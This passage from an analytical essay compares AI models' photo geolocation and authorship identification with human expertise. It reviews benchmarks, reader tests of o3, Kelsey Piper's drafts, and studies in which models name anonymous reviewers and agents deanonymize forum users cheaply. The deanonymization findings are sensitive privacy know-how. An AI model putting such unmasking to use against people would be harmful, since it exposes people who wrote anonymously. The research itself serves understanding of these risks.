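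Zhang and colleagues designed these problems so that no short description of the picture would contain the answer. The problems therefore test a particular weakness, and the scores would be a misleading summary of how well models see in general. The full VRIQ benchmark is broader, with 1,391 puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests, and the gap between people and models is smaller on it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report that people got 90.3 per cent right on abstract figures and 97.7 per cent on pictures of real objects and scenes. The best model scores were 70.9 per cent on abstract figures, by GPT-5.6 Sol, and 78.2 per cent on real objects and scenes, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither benchmark includes the newest models, which may do better.

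Neither benchmark involves geolocation, and identifying where a photo was taken doesn't require following a rope. A rough impression of the vegetation can be enough to name a country, whereas one mistake makes a count wrong. This helps explain how Opus 4.8 could be the best agent in GeoGuesser Bench despite solving two of the 85 problems.

The same unevenness can appear within one picture. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes a reader who gave o3 a badly lit photograph of a French town square. The model inferred correctly from subtle differences between makes of car and from barely visible lines on the street. But it spent over five minutes on the name of a shop, which appeared twice with different letters hidden each time. The reader thought a person would have put the name together instantly.

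The models' lead over ordinary people at geolocation is therefore more likely to come from knowledge than from sharper sight. Supporters of the continuity view would have a better case if they dropped "higher fidelity" and claimed that models often take in less of a picture than an expert does but have far more knowledge to compare it with. Supporters of the difference view can reply that no human expert is excellent at geolocation yet unable to follow a rope. That seems right, but the models' unusual weaknesses don't show that their successes depend on cues people couldn't learn.

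## Whether success depends on places the system has already seen

If the models' lead comes from knowledge, they should do best on the places their training data covered most. This suggests a third explanation for o3's correct answers, separate from the continuity and difference views. Its training data may have included so many pictures of certain places that another was easy to locate. Locating Marina State Beach and the trail above Gorak Shep would then seem astonishing only because most people don't realise how often visitors photograph those places.

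### Ten photographs and a rule of thumb

After Alexander published his test, readers tried o3 on their own pictures. The most thorough was a commenter called Disordered Fermion, whose results are in the follow-up on Astral Codex Ten. Fermion used Alexander's prompt on ten photographs, removed the metadata as Alexander had, and ran each one separately.

| | o3's answer | True place | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
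| 1 | Honshu, Japan | Central Illinois | 10,500 km |
| 2 | Mount Rogers, Virginia | Spruce Knob, West Virginia | 280 km |
| 3 | Lansing, Michigan | College Park, Maryland | 760 km |
| 4 | Valley of the Cross, Jerusalem | Jerusalem | Under 1 km |
| 5 | A resort on the Gulf of Papagayo, Costa Rica | The same resort | None |
| 6 | South Wales | Buffalo, New York | 5,500 km |
| 7 | Packard Building, Detroit | Ford Piquette plant, Detroit | 3 km |
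| 8 | Fort Frederick State Park, Maryland | The same park | None |
| 9 | Atlanta, Georgia | Gatlinburg, Tennessee | 230 km |
| 10 | Southern California | Six Flags, New Jersey | 3,800 km |

Fermion concluded that o3 was very accurate at tourist destinations, where people take a lot of pictures. Fermion gave the fourth, fifth and eighth photographs as examples, and the seventh as a partial example.

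Other readers' results seemed to fit. Vadim tested o3 on several streets in Siberia, using pictures that had never been online. It recognised Russia when it saw an inscription or a flag. Without one, it sometimes got the country wrong, and even when it got the country right, it was usually thousands of kilometres off. Another reader gave it a mountain scene in Kyrgyzstan with plenty of rock and foliage. o3 guessed Colorado, more than 10,000 km away. On a second attempt, it suggested Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Argentina, but nowhere in Central Asia.

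Alexander thought Fermion's rule was the most insightful anybody had offered. The beach and the Nepalese trail attract tourists, while his Michigan house and Vadim's streets don't. He thought his later mountain pictures also fitted the rule, since o3 recognised Mount Fuji but missed Mount Olympus, which he judged less touristy.

This is weak evidence, mainly because Fermion sorted the photographs after seeing the results. The four in the tourist group all had errors of 3 km or less, and the other six all had errors of at least 230 km. Random sorting would produce that split only once in 210 tries. But Six Flags is an amusement park, and Gatlinburg is a resort town beside a famous national park. If both count as tourist destinations, o3 found four out of six, and chance would put all four hits in that group about once in 14 tries. The bare plain in New Mexico also fits the rule poorly, because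 o3 came within 177 km of a spot that almost nobody visits.

Even if the rule is right, it has more than one possible cause. Tourists go to places that look unusual, so those places would be easier to locate even if the training data covered everywhere equally.

Popular places also have higher prior odds. The reader with the Kyrgyz picture guessed that the training data might hold 100 times as many pictures of Colorado's mountains. If so, and if the model's prior odds matched that ratio, the evidence in the picture would have to favour Kyrgyzstan by more than 100 to 1 before the model chose it. That would take 26 independent cues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. As with Marina, favouring the popular place is usually sensible, but it looks foolish when somebody deliberately picks an obscure mountain.

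### Results by city and region

Mukherjee and colleagues come closest to a proper test of the tourist rule, because they sorted their 100 cities into five tiers by annual visitor numbers before testing any model. New York and Tokyo are in the top tier, and Inuvik is in the bottom. Given four fixed views of each place, all six models were less accurate in the bottom tier than in the top. GPT-5 Mini's average accuracy fell from 76 to 56 per cent and Gemma 3's from 57 to 26 per cent.

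The tiers are a rough measure of fame. The bottom tier includes Siem Reap in Cambodia, where most visitors to Angkor Wat stay, and the top tier has only 34 locations in five cities. Still, the decline is large and appears in every model, so it supports the rule much better than ten holiday pictures do.

The models' errors were also larger in developing countries, by an average of about 630 to 1,190 km depending on the model. Poor photographs can't explain this, since the pictures from developing countries were slightly newer and just as sharp. But all five top-tier cities are in developed countries, and once Mukherjee and colleagues allowed for tier, a country's level of development made no significant difference for any model. So fame may explain much of what looks like an effect of wealth. Their figures for naming the right country are less reliable. In one analysis, the gap between the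 two groups of countries for Gemini 3.0 Flash is 26 percentage points, while in another it is 2.5 points and could easily be chance.

A place's fame can't be the only factor either. GPT-5 Mini's mean error was 656 km in Northern America but 350 km in Eastern Europe, even though a model built by an American company was presumably trained on more pictures of the United States. Northern America is huge, and many of its suburbs look alike, which made the Michigan house hard for o3 to locate.

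The largest errors came from Melanesia, where every model missed by more than 10,000 km on average, about as far off as a random point on the globe would be. The sample had only eight locations there. Mistaking Pacific islands for Caribbean ones would produce errors of this size.

*VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar differences on its FairLocator test, which uses 1,200 Street View images and four models that are now old. On average, the models named the correct city for 52 per cent of images from cities of more than 10 million people and 38 per cent of those from smaller cities. They did so for 56 per cent of images from a group of mostly Western countries and 37 per cent of those from Africa.

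The wrong answers are more informative than the averages because they suggest that the models recognized the country and then guessed its most familiar city. One part of FairLocator used equal numbers of images from ten cities in each country, and each model answered three times per image. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 131 times out of 300 for Nigeria, although only 30 of those answers could have been right. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "São Paulo" 181 times out of 300 for Brazil. Both models usually named the right country.

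Models show the same habit with Korean street scenes. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested ten models on 1,080 of these scenes. The models came within 20 km on 37 per cent of urban scenes and 14 per cent of rural ones, and many of their wrong answers were Seoul. When answers had to be within 1 km or less, the models did best on landmarks and worst on homes and natural scenery, as Fermion's rule predicts. When answers only had to be within 100 km, the type of place hardly mattered.

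One of the ten models was HyperCLOVA X, made by the Korean company Naver and presumably trained on far more Korean material than American models were. Yet it and o3 each came within 20 km on about 38 per cent of the scenes, and o3 came within 1 km more than twice as often. HyperCLOVA X is probably a weaker model in general, so this only weakly suggests that more exposure to a country isn't enough by itself.

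### Counting the training pictures

Visitor numbers and population are stand-ins for exposure, because the companies that make the large models don't publish their training data. Huang and colleagues suspected that unbalanced data caused the differences they found, but they didn't test this. Researchers who train their own models can count the pictures directly.

*OpenStreetView-5M* (2024) introduced a collection of about five million street-level images and reported a correlation of −0.25 between the density of images in an area and the size of its model's error. The error tends to be smaller where images are plentiful, but a straight-line relation of that strength accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation.

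*Scaling Image Geo-Localization to Continent Level* (2025) also reports lower accuracy where training images are scarce, because the model relies on irrelevant details there. But accuracy also rose with population density, which the paper attributes to city centres having more distinctive sights than country roads. Haas and colleagues expected the same of PIGEON, whose median error was under 10 km in the most densely populated fifth of their Street View locations. Cities provide more training pictures and more cues in each new picture, so the higher accuracy there can't all be due to the extra training pictures.

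The most useful comparison is between test photographs taken close to a training photograph and those that were not. *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 86.5 and 97.2 per cent of the photographs in the usual Flickr tests were within 1 km of a training photograph. The figure was 0.1 per cent for the street images of OpenStreetView-5M, which keeps its test and training locations at least 1 km apart. One version of the paper's model still named the right country for 83 per cent of those street images, the right region for 60 per cent and the right city for 25 per cent.

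So a purpose-built model can usually name the country without having trained on a picture of the same spot. The 1 km gap isn't a perfect safeguard, because the next village may have the same lamp posts. Wei and colleagues also built their model on two ready-made image models, and the gap doesn't apply to the pictures those were trained on.

General-purpose models are harder to check. *Pinpoint* (2026) warns that two popular Flickr test sets, both from 2017, are probably in these models' training data, and *From Pixels to Places* collected new images partly for this reason. The 237 photographs that Hays and Efros chose are even older, so PIGEOTTO's high score on them may be partly due to CLIP having been trained on them.

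### Recall, regional knowledge and inference

"Having seen a place" can mean having seen the exact scene, such as one bend in the trail above Gorak Shep, or having seen enough of the region to recognise its typical look. Someone who has walked all over Nepal would recognise the stone and the paths at a bend they had never reached. A model might also infer a location from general geography, without having seen any pictures of the region. For example, outside the tropics, a midday shadow that points south means the place is in the southern hemisphere.

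These abilities give different results on different photographs.

| Photograph | Recall of a scene | Knowledge of a region's look | Inference from general geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| New picture of a much-photographed spot | Finds the spot | Finds the region | Finds the climate or hemisphere |
| Unvisited spot in a familiar region | Fails | Finds the region | Finds the climate or hemisphere |
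| Spot in a region the model has hardly met | Fails | Names a familiar place that looks similar | Still finds the climate or hemisphere |
| Familiar landmark in the wrong surroundings | Names the original landmark's city | Favours the region that the surroundings match | Rejects a city with the wrong climate |

Huang and colleagues ran two tests with new photographs. First they compared Street View images of the same 30 spots in Denver, Las Vegas and New York from 2014, 2019 and 2024. The 2024 images were too recent for the models to have trained on. The models named the right city for 79 per cent of the 2014 images, 85 per cent of the 2019 images and 82 per cent of the 2024 images. They can't have depended much on having seen the exact images before, though they could still have trained on older images of the same spots.

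Then they used their own unpublished photographs, ten from each of six large cities. GPT-4o named the right city 88 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69 per cent for Street View images of the same cities. This is strong evidence against the model matching stored files. It is weak evidence about unfamiliar places, because all six cities are among the most photographed in the world and people tend to photograph interesting things.

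For altered scenes, the best evidence comes from landmarks with copies elsewhere. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, give the example of the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas, which leads models to answer Paris. They measure how far a landmark misleads a model by masking it and comparing the answers. If t is the true place and m is the place the model names when it sees the landmark alone, the harm is

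BH = log [P(t | masked) / P(m | masked)] − log [P(t | full) / P(m | full)]

Suppose a model gives Las Vegas a probability of 50 per cent and Paris 10 per cent when the tower is masked, but 10 and 80 per cent when the tower is visible. The odds on Las Vegas against Paris fall from 5:1 to 1:8, a factor of 40. In effect, the model treats the tower as a cue with a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of Paris.

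Zhou and colleagues collected 3,000 pictures in which a landmark misled a model in this way. Most of the models they tested named the right city for fewer than 20 per cent of the pictures. The model misled by the José Martí plaque was therefore not an isolated case, but the result doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, because the team chose the pictures for being misleading.

o3 passed one test of this kind. A reader of Alexander's gave it a picture of Tianducheng, a Chinese development built to look like Paris, and it named the place correctly. It may have noticed that the surroundings were wrong for France. But Tianducheng is famous for its copy of the Eiffel Tower, so o3 could also have recalled the copy.

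These tests best support the explanation that the models rely on regional knowledge. The models can locate photographs they were not trained on, and their wrong answers are often better-known places that look similar. The evidence for inference is weaker, because few of the test pictures come from regions that are scarce in the training data. o3 may have identified the terrain and climate of the Kyrgyz mountains correctly but lacked Central Asian scenery to match them with.

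### Experts also have to learn places

People also rely on having seen places before, so an AI system's reliance on this doesn't favour either the difference view or the continuity view. Sam Patterson keeps flashcards, and Trevor Rainbolt has spent years looking at Street View. Huang and colleagues asked university students to locate 100 of their images without search engines. The students named the right country 9.5 per cent of the time, and most said they were purely guessing.

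Measuring how quickly accuracy falls as places become less familiar would help to decide between the views. The continuity view would gain support if champions and models both did well in regions they had studied and lost accuracy at a similar rate elsewhere. The difference view would gain support if a model still located photographs precisely in regions it had hardly seen, while experts who know climate, plants and rocks well could not. If the model lost accuracy much faster than the experts, it would look more like a very large memory, and people would be the better generalisers.

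Google occasionally opens Street View in a new country, which would allow a fair test. Researchers could give champions and a model the same few hundred labelled pictures before either had studied the new coverage, then test them on other parts of the country. The model's training data would still include ordinary photographs of the country, so a rarely photographed one would be best. None of these studies ran a similar test with experts and models, and none included this autumn's flagship models, which may do better in unfamiliar places than o3 did in Kyrgyzstan.

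## Naming the author of a text

Language models can also name the author of an unsigned text, sometimes an unpublished one, and the people they name often can't tell what in the text identified them. As with photo geolocation, a model may be doing what a person does, such as an editor who recognises a columnist from her first paragraph, but with far more columnists in memory, or it may have an ability that no editor has. Text is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can get thousands of unpublished texts whose authors they already know.

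### Counting small words

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is much older than language models. Its best-known success is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the Federalist Papers. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote these 85 essays in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution, and signed them all "Publius". Hamilton and Madison both later claimed to have written the same twelve.

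Hamilton and Madison both averaged about 35 words a sentence, so sentence length couldn't distinguish them. Mosteller and Wallace relied mainly on function words, such as "upon", "by" and "to", which hold sentences together. An essay on war will mention armies more often than an essay on taxes, but the subject gives a writer no reason to prefer "upon" to "on". In the essays of undisputed authorship, Hamilton used "upon" about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about 0.2 times.

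Suppose for simplicity that each man used the word at random at his usual rate, r_H for Hamilton and r_M for Madison. If an essay of n thousand words contains "upon" k times, the likelihood ratio in Madison's favour is

LR = (r_M / r_H)^k × e^((r_H − r_M)n)

If a 2,000-word essay never uses "upon", the odds favour Madison by about 270 to 1. One "upon" cuts the odds to 18 to 1, and a second cuts them to 1.2 to 1. Writers tend to repeat a word they have just used, so Mosteller and Wallace chose a distribution with more spread, which makes each word weaker evidence. They still found strong odds for Madison in all twelve essays after combining the evidence from about thirty words.

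Function words are an awkward case for the argument about cues that people cannot learn. Anyone can learn to look for a single word such as "upon", but hardly anyone could track the rates of thirty common words while reading without a pencil or a computer.

Stylometry normally needs a list of candidates, which can be long, and samples of each one's writing. In 2012, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tried to match anonymous posts to their authors among 100,000 blogs, and their program's first choice was right more than 20 per cent of the time. Piper and others have given language models neither a list nor samples.

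### Why predicting words favours knowing the writer

Truesight is an informal term for a language model inferring who wrote a text or what the writer is like. Some people use the word more widely. For example, the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website lists Scott Alexander's GeoGuessr posts alongside reports of models naming authors.

*Truesight*, a benchmark proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, attributes the ability to training. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and knowing who is writing is one of the best guides to what comes next. An economist and a schoolchild would finish the same sentence differently, and so would the same blogger when sober at noon and after drinking late at night. A model predicts better when it works out who is writing and in what state, even if nobody asks it to.

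In symbols, the probability of the next word w is a weighted average over possible writers a:

P(w | text) = Σ P(a | text) × P(w | a, text)

In the Federalist Papers, for example, Hamilton usually wrote "while" and Madison usually wrote "whilst". If each man had been perfectly consistent, a model that could not tell which of them was writing would give each word a probability of 50 per cent, and the training penalty would be 1 bit whichever word came next. If the model instead gave Madison a probability of 95 per cent and "whilst" came next, the penalty would be only 0.07 bits. The reduction on one word is tiny, but a writer's habits affect almost every sentence, and training covers an enormous amount of text.

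The model doesn't need a name for any of this, since it could do nearly as well by recognising the sort of person who writes "whilst". But a great deal of text includes a byline, a signature or replies that address the writer by name, and predicting those does require the name. The model gets many training examples of this for somebody who has published hundreds of signed articles, and almost none for somebody who writes only to friends.

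### Kelsey Piper's drafts

In April 2026, a year after o3 located her beach, Kelsey Piper tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on her own writing. She reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that she gave it 125 words from an unpublished draft about *Servant of the People*, a Ukrainian television comedy, and Claude named her as the most likely author. She then tested it on writing less like her usual work.

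| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft about a television series | Kelsey Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Report on a pupil's progress in writing | Kelsey Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Kelsey Piper | K. J. Parker | Not given |
| College application essay from 15 years earlier | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | Not given |

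As a precaution, Piper turned off Claude's memory of earlier chats and used its incognito mode. She got the same answer when she used the programming interface instead of the chat application, and a friend got it on his own computer. One of her readers at first got Alexander and Yglesias, then noticed that both were on a list of favourite writers saved in the reader's settings. After deleting the list, the reader repeatedly got Piper.

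The subject matter may have helped. Piper acknowledges that the first draft was obviously the start of a political column, which leaves far fewer likely authors. The college essay described competitive debating, which she has written about publicly.

The test failed on Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. When Piper gave Claude messages that one close friend had written in a private group chat, it guessed Piper and another of the author's close friends in the group. For other passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from those around them. Claude seems to have recognised the circle of friends and named its best-known members, much like the geolocation models that recognised South Korea and answered Seoul.

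Those misses also reveal a weakness in the test. A model that answered "Kelsey Piper" for any thoughtful essay from her circle would have scored five out of five on her drafts. Piper has often written about asking models to guess authors, and one reader suggested that a model could have learned from this that her name is a good answer when it is asked to guess. To rule that out, she would have needed to test Claude on many texts by writers who resemble her and count how often it named her by mistake.

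Piper found the reasons Claude and ChatGPT gave "absolute nonsense". Claude linked her to the film review by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film, *To Be or Not to Be*, which she doubts. ChatGPT wrote that the college essay was clearly by somebody who would grow up to explain complex policy. Piper believes that the models respond to tics of style too slight for people to notice, then invent a deduction to explain their answer. It is plausible that the deductions are invented, given how badly geolocation models explain their answers. But that doesn't show that the cues are too slight for people to notice, since a model could just as easily respond to an ordinary cue and describe it badly.

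### Thousands of authors and no list of candidates

A model cannot succeed merely by favouring one name when the texts have thousands of different authors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote each of 18,677 texts. They gave the models one text at a time, with no web search, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. They sent nearly all the texts through programming interfaces to keep out information about the person running the test. In an early run, a coding application had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written.

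Most of the texts were anonymous peer reviews of papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hal Daumé III, one of the study's authors, had been a programme co-chair of the conference and had ethical approval to study its 15,136 reviews, which neither he nor the conference had made public. He ran that part of the study alone, so his colleagues never saw the reviews.

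Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them. That figure allows for small variations, such as an abbreviated first name, and falls to 50 per cent with exact matching. Claude Opus 5.5 got 49 per cent, Gemini 4 Argon 38, GPT-6.1 Sol 22 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.

The reviews came from 3,342 people. Picking one of them takes just under 12 bits of information, slightly more than naming the Llano Estacado did. The models' task was harder because they weren't given the list of people. Fable 5.2 can't have memorized the answers, since nobody had published them.

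The other texts were mostly public writing that appeared after the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, including comments on the discussion site Reddit. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31 per cent of the 1,258 comments. Its accuracy ranged from 79 per cent in a forum about the programming language C++ to 13 per cent in one about anthropology.

Accuracy varied even more with how much the writer had written. The table gives Fable 5.2's accuracy for the least and most exposed writers in three collections. Goodreads is a site where readers rate books. The familiarity ratings are the model's own.

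| Texts | Least exposed writers | Named correctly | Most exposed writers | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | No posts in that forum in the past year | 2% | Over 500 posts in the past year | 69% |
| Short stories and novel extracts | No Goodreads profile | 4% | Over 10,000 ratings | 100% |
| ICML 2020 reviews | Reviewers the model rates as unknown | 0% | Reviewers it rates as very familiar | 76% |

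Desai and colleagues got those ratings by showing a model only a name or username and asking how familiar it was, on a scale from 0 to 3. The ratings predicted success surprisingly well. For a randomly chosen pair of Reddit accounts, one that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it didn't, ranking them by the model's ratings is correct 89 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Ranking them by number of posts in the past year is correct 78 per cent of the time. The ratings aren't an independent measure of exposure, because they already reflect what the model managed to learn. But the model gave them before it saw the text, so they can't simply be excuses for wrong answers.

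Accuracy falls much more steeply for obscure writers than for obscure places. GPT-5 Mini kept about three-quarters of its geolocation accuracy in the least visited cities, whereas Fable 5.2 kept almost none of its accuracy with the least active Reddit users. One reason is that a village nobody photographs still looks like its region, but a model can't work out from a paragraph the name of a person it has never come across. Failing to name an unknown writer is therefore poor evidence that a model reads style badly, because even a perfect reader of style would fail.

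### Style or subject

A colleague can often guess who reviewed a paper because few people work on the problem. If models succeed in the same way, they are using familiar cues, however impressive the results. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 new papers about language processing that an AI-text detector had labelled as human. When given only five keywords and asked to name two researchers who worked on the problem, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 12 per cent of the papers. With the title and abstract, it did so for 53 per cent. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author for 76 per cent.

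So a brief account of the subject was enough for about two-thirds of the successes. The rest need not have depended on writing style, because a full paper also describes its methods and discusses its authors' earlier work. Citations of a writer's own work are a strong cue. Only 106 of the study's 1,559 public peer reviews cited the reviewer's own publications. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80 per cent of those and 17 per cent of the others.

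Paraphrasing provides another test, since it changes the wording and is supposed to leave the content alone. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style. Opus 5.5's accuracy then fell from 17 to 10 per cent on Reddit comments, and from about 41 to 15 per cent on a smaller set of private reviews contributed by six researchers. Wording evidently matters, particularly in the reviews, though a rewrite can also lose details that help identify the author.

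Famous writers were harder to disguise. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by people it rated as very familiar, and still identified 27 or 28 after the rewriting. By contrast, the models named only 1 to 4 per cent of reviewers whose public reviews the detector labelled as AI-written. If the AI had supplied some of the opinions as well as the prose, those reviews would have contained little from the reviewer for the models to recognise.

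A good reader would use many of the cues that Fable 5.2 gave. For a review in *Nature Sustainability*, it relied on the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view about long-run growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. For a story in *The New Yorker*, it cited dropped subjects, sentences beginning with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks, all typical of Joyce Carol Oates. Its confidence was 93 per cent for Oates and 27 per cent for the reviewer, and both identifications were correct.

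These explanations are much better than the ones Piper received. The researchers also used a search-assisted model to check other models' explanations of 2,000 ICML reviews, and it found support for 96 per cent of the 5,414 factual claims it assessed. But the claims in an explanation can be true without being the real reasons for the model's answer, so removing the cue and asking again would be a better test, as it is for photographs.

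There is firmer evidence about style in another part of the study, where models had to say which company's AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 was right for 98 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Desai and colleagues compared the answers with Burrows' Delta, a standard stylometric measure published in 2002. For each common word, it expresses a writer's rate as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The distance between writers A and B is the average difference over n features:

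Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |z_i(A) − z_i(B)|

They used the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. Among AI models from other companies, the closer a model's writing was to Claude's rather than GPT's on this measure, the more often the tested models mistook it for Claude's (rank correlation 0.85). The tested models' answers therefore follow differences that a simple program can count, and explaining them doesn't require a new kind of perception, although the result doesn't prove that the models relied on those particular features. The same comparison on Piper's drafts, or on the ICML reviews, would show whether her imperceptible tics are anything more than what Mosteller and Wallace counted.

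### What people can do

People do recognise the writing of people they know. In 1995, David Kaczynski read the manifesto of the Unabomber, who had been posting bombs in the United States since 1978, and noticed the phrase "cool-headed logicians", which his brother Ted used. He helped lead the FBI to Ted, who was the bomber. But David had 35,000 words to read, and his wife had already suggested Ted as a suspect. We also can't tell from a famous success like this how often people suspect the wrong relative.

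Peer review offers a rough human baseline. In 2016, Claire Le Goues and colleagues asked reviewers at three software conferences whether they could guess who had written the anonymous papers they were reviewing. Between 74 and 90 per cent of reviews, depending on the conference, contained no correct guess. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on the topic guessed more often but were no more likely to be right. Excluding papers that the detector labelled as AI-written, Fable 5.2 named at least one author for 46 per cent of the recent language-processing papers in Desai and colleagues' study.

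That comparison favors the model. Many of the reviewers never offered a guess and had no particular reason to try, whereas the researchers told the models to answer even when unsure. The papers also came from different fields and years. A fair test would use people who knew the field and reward them for guessing.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested people and a model on an easier task than naming an author. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, they had to pick the one by the man. On 100 test pairs, where guessing would get 50 per cent right, five annotators got 60 per cent and the model got 80 per cent. The model used no human labels. Instead, it chose answers for a set of examples so that each answer was predictable from the others, and it scored as well as it did with the correct labels.

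Wen and colleagues call the model's ability at this task "strongly superhuman". The model was certainly better than these five people, but they were not experts in style, and the paper doesn't describe anyone teaching them which cues to look for. They scored only 54 per cent on another 48 pairs, so most of them may have had little idea which cues mattered. A little instruction might have helped them a great deal, as with chick-sexing.

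None of these results shows that a model can beat the best human experts when they have ample time. For naming authors, the right comparison would be with a small team made up of a stylometrician with a computer and a few people who had edited or worked with the candidates. The team would probably do well if the candidates were a dozen columnists, but badly if they were 3,342 machine-learning researchers, most of whom its members would never have read.

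### Controls for a fair test

*Truesight*, written before the results from Desai and colleagues, criticizes the evidence as mostly striking anecdotes. It proposes TruesightBench, a benchmark not yet built at the time of writing, to distinguish recognizing an author's style from easier ways of identifying the author.

One control is to mask the names of people, places and organisations, so that a model can't identify a German engineer from his employer's name. Another is to standardise punctuation and layout, since a distinctive signature or an unusual dash might otherwise reveal the author. Testing paraphrased copies would then show how much accuracy depends on wording. If accuracy stays high after paraphrasing but falls sharply when names are masked, the model was mostly relying on subject matter.

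*Truesight* also proposes a separate test on private authors, recruited people whose writing has never been in a model's training data. A model couldn't produce their names on its own, so it would have to choose from a short list. To identify them by style, it would also need samples of each person's writing, just as Mosteller and Wallace needed Hamilton's undisputed essays.

The most useful control for deciding between the two views would be to give human readers, a conventional stylometric program and the model the same samples from twenty unknown writers, then have each attribute new passages on new subjects. This would remove the model's advantage in having read more. If the model won easily and trained readers could not catch up even after somebody explained its cues, there would be real support for the view that its ability is different in kind. If the stylometric program did just as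 well, the model's success with famous authors would look like ordinary stylometry applied to far more text.

Models may also be able to identify authors they don't name, because their developers often train them not to speculate about people. *Truesight* therefore recommends measuring the probability a model gives to each option instead of relying on what it writes. Refusals made little difference to most of the results from Desai and colleagues, whose models refused fewer than 2 per cent of the texts. However, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when used through a coding application, compared with only 14 through the programming interface.

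### Breadth and cost

The best argument for calling this ability new is the number of writers one system can recognise. Fable 5.2 identified machine-learning reviewers, Reddit users, novelists and scientists in other fields without preparation. An experienced editor might know the prose of a few hundred people. To match the system on the ICML collection, a person would first have to learn how thousands of reviewers write, then spend about seven months reading the reviews, at five minutes each and 40 hours a week.

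Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied a task closer to detective work than to stylometry. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked AI agents with web access to find the person. The agents correctly identified 226 users (67 per cent), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly declined to answer in the remaining cases.

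Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours, but this is a judgement, not a timed result. At three hours per user, one investigator would need about 25 working weeks to cover all 338 users, while the agents would cost at most about $1,350. The success rate would probably be lower for people trying to hide, since everyone in the sample had willingly linked their two accounts.

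A second experiment compared new and older automated methods at matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles while keeping 99 per cent of the claimed matches correct. The system built on language models found 45 per cent of the true matches, and an adaptation of an earlier technique found 0.1 per cent. The earlier technique came from work on film ratings and needs structured data, so it was unlikely to do well on ordinary conversation. Until language models could read such conversation, people had to do much of this work.

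Lermen and colleagues argue that their system exploits "the same signals that a skilled investigator would recognize" and mainly reduces the cost. In their view, the cues are the same, but lower cost alone can transform the effects. They didn't test the claim about signals by giving the profiles to investigators, but it is easy to believe, because an investigator would look for jobs, home towns and hobbies.

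These studies show that identifying large numbers of people is now practical, but they don't measure how many people do it. They therefore don't test the strict version of the difference view, which predicts actual use, such as employers checking every anonymous complaint or authors unmasking every hostile reviewer. Nobody would have paid an expert to do either routinely, but an attempt now costs a few dollars or less.

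Some writers will also be more exposed than others. Prolific writers can do little to protect themselves, because deleting old posts doesn't remove what an existing model has learned from them. People who publish almost nothing are much safer from a model working with a single text, and a relative or former colleague may still be the reader most likely to recognise their writing.

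## How the skill changes with scale, training and effort

OpenAI's o3 had been available for two weeks when Kelsey Piper posted her picture of the beach, and Goedecke points out that nobody had yet noticed how well it could geolocate. To most people the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Earlier models may have lacked it, or perhaps nobody had asked them to try. The difference matters because one meaning of "qualitatively new" is that an ability appears abruptly as models grow. Models can also improve without growing, if developers train them on the task or let them compute for longer before answering, and the result may look the same from outside.

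### Jumps in ability and jumps in the score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance until models reached a certain size, then rose well above chance. One is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected its design was at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance without the redesign they had proposed. Extending the flat trend in smaller models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

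It is less clear that the rise was sharp. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion parameters, about a ninth as many, so performance could have improved gradually between the two sizes without anyone measuring it.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many such jumps appear only because of the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump with scale, while the probability that the same models give to each correct word or word fragment rises smoothly.

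The three-digit sums were a short example of this. If an answer takes ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. In the table, p rises by the same amount from each row to the next. The last column gives the training penalty for the whole answer, −10 log₂ p.

| Accuracy per step | Whole answer right | Penalty in bits |
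|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 6.2 |
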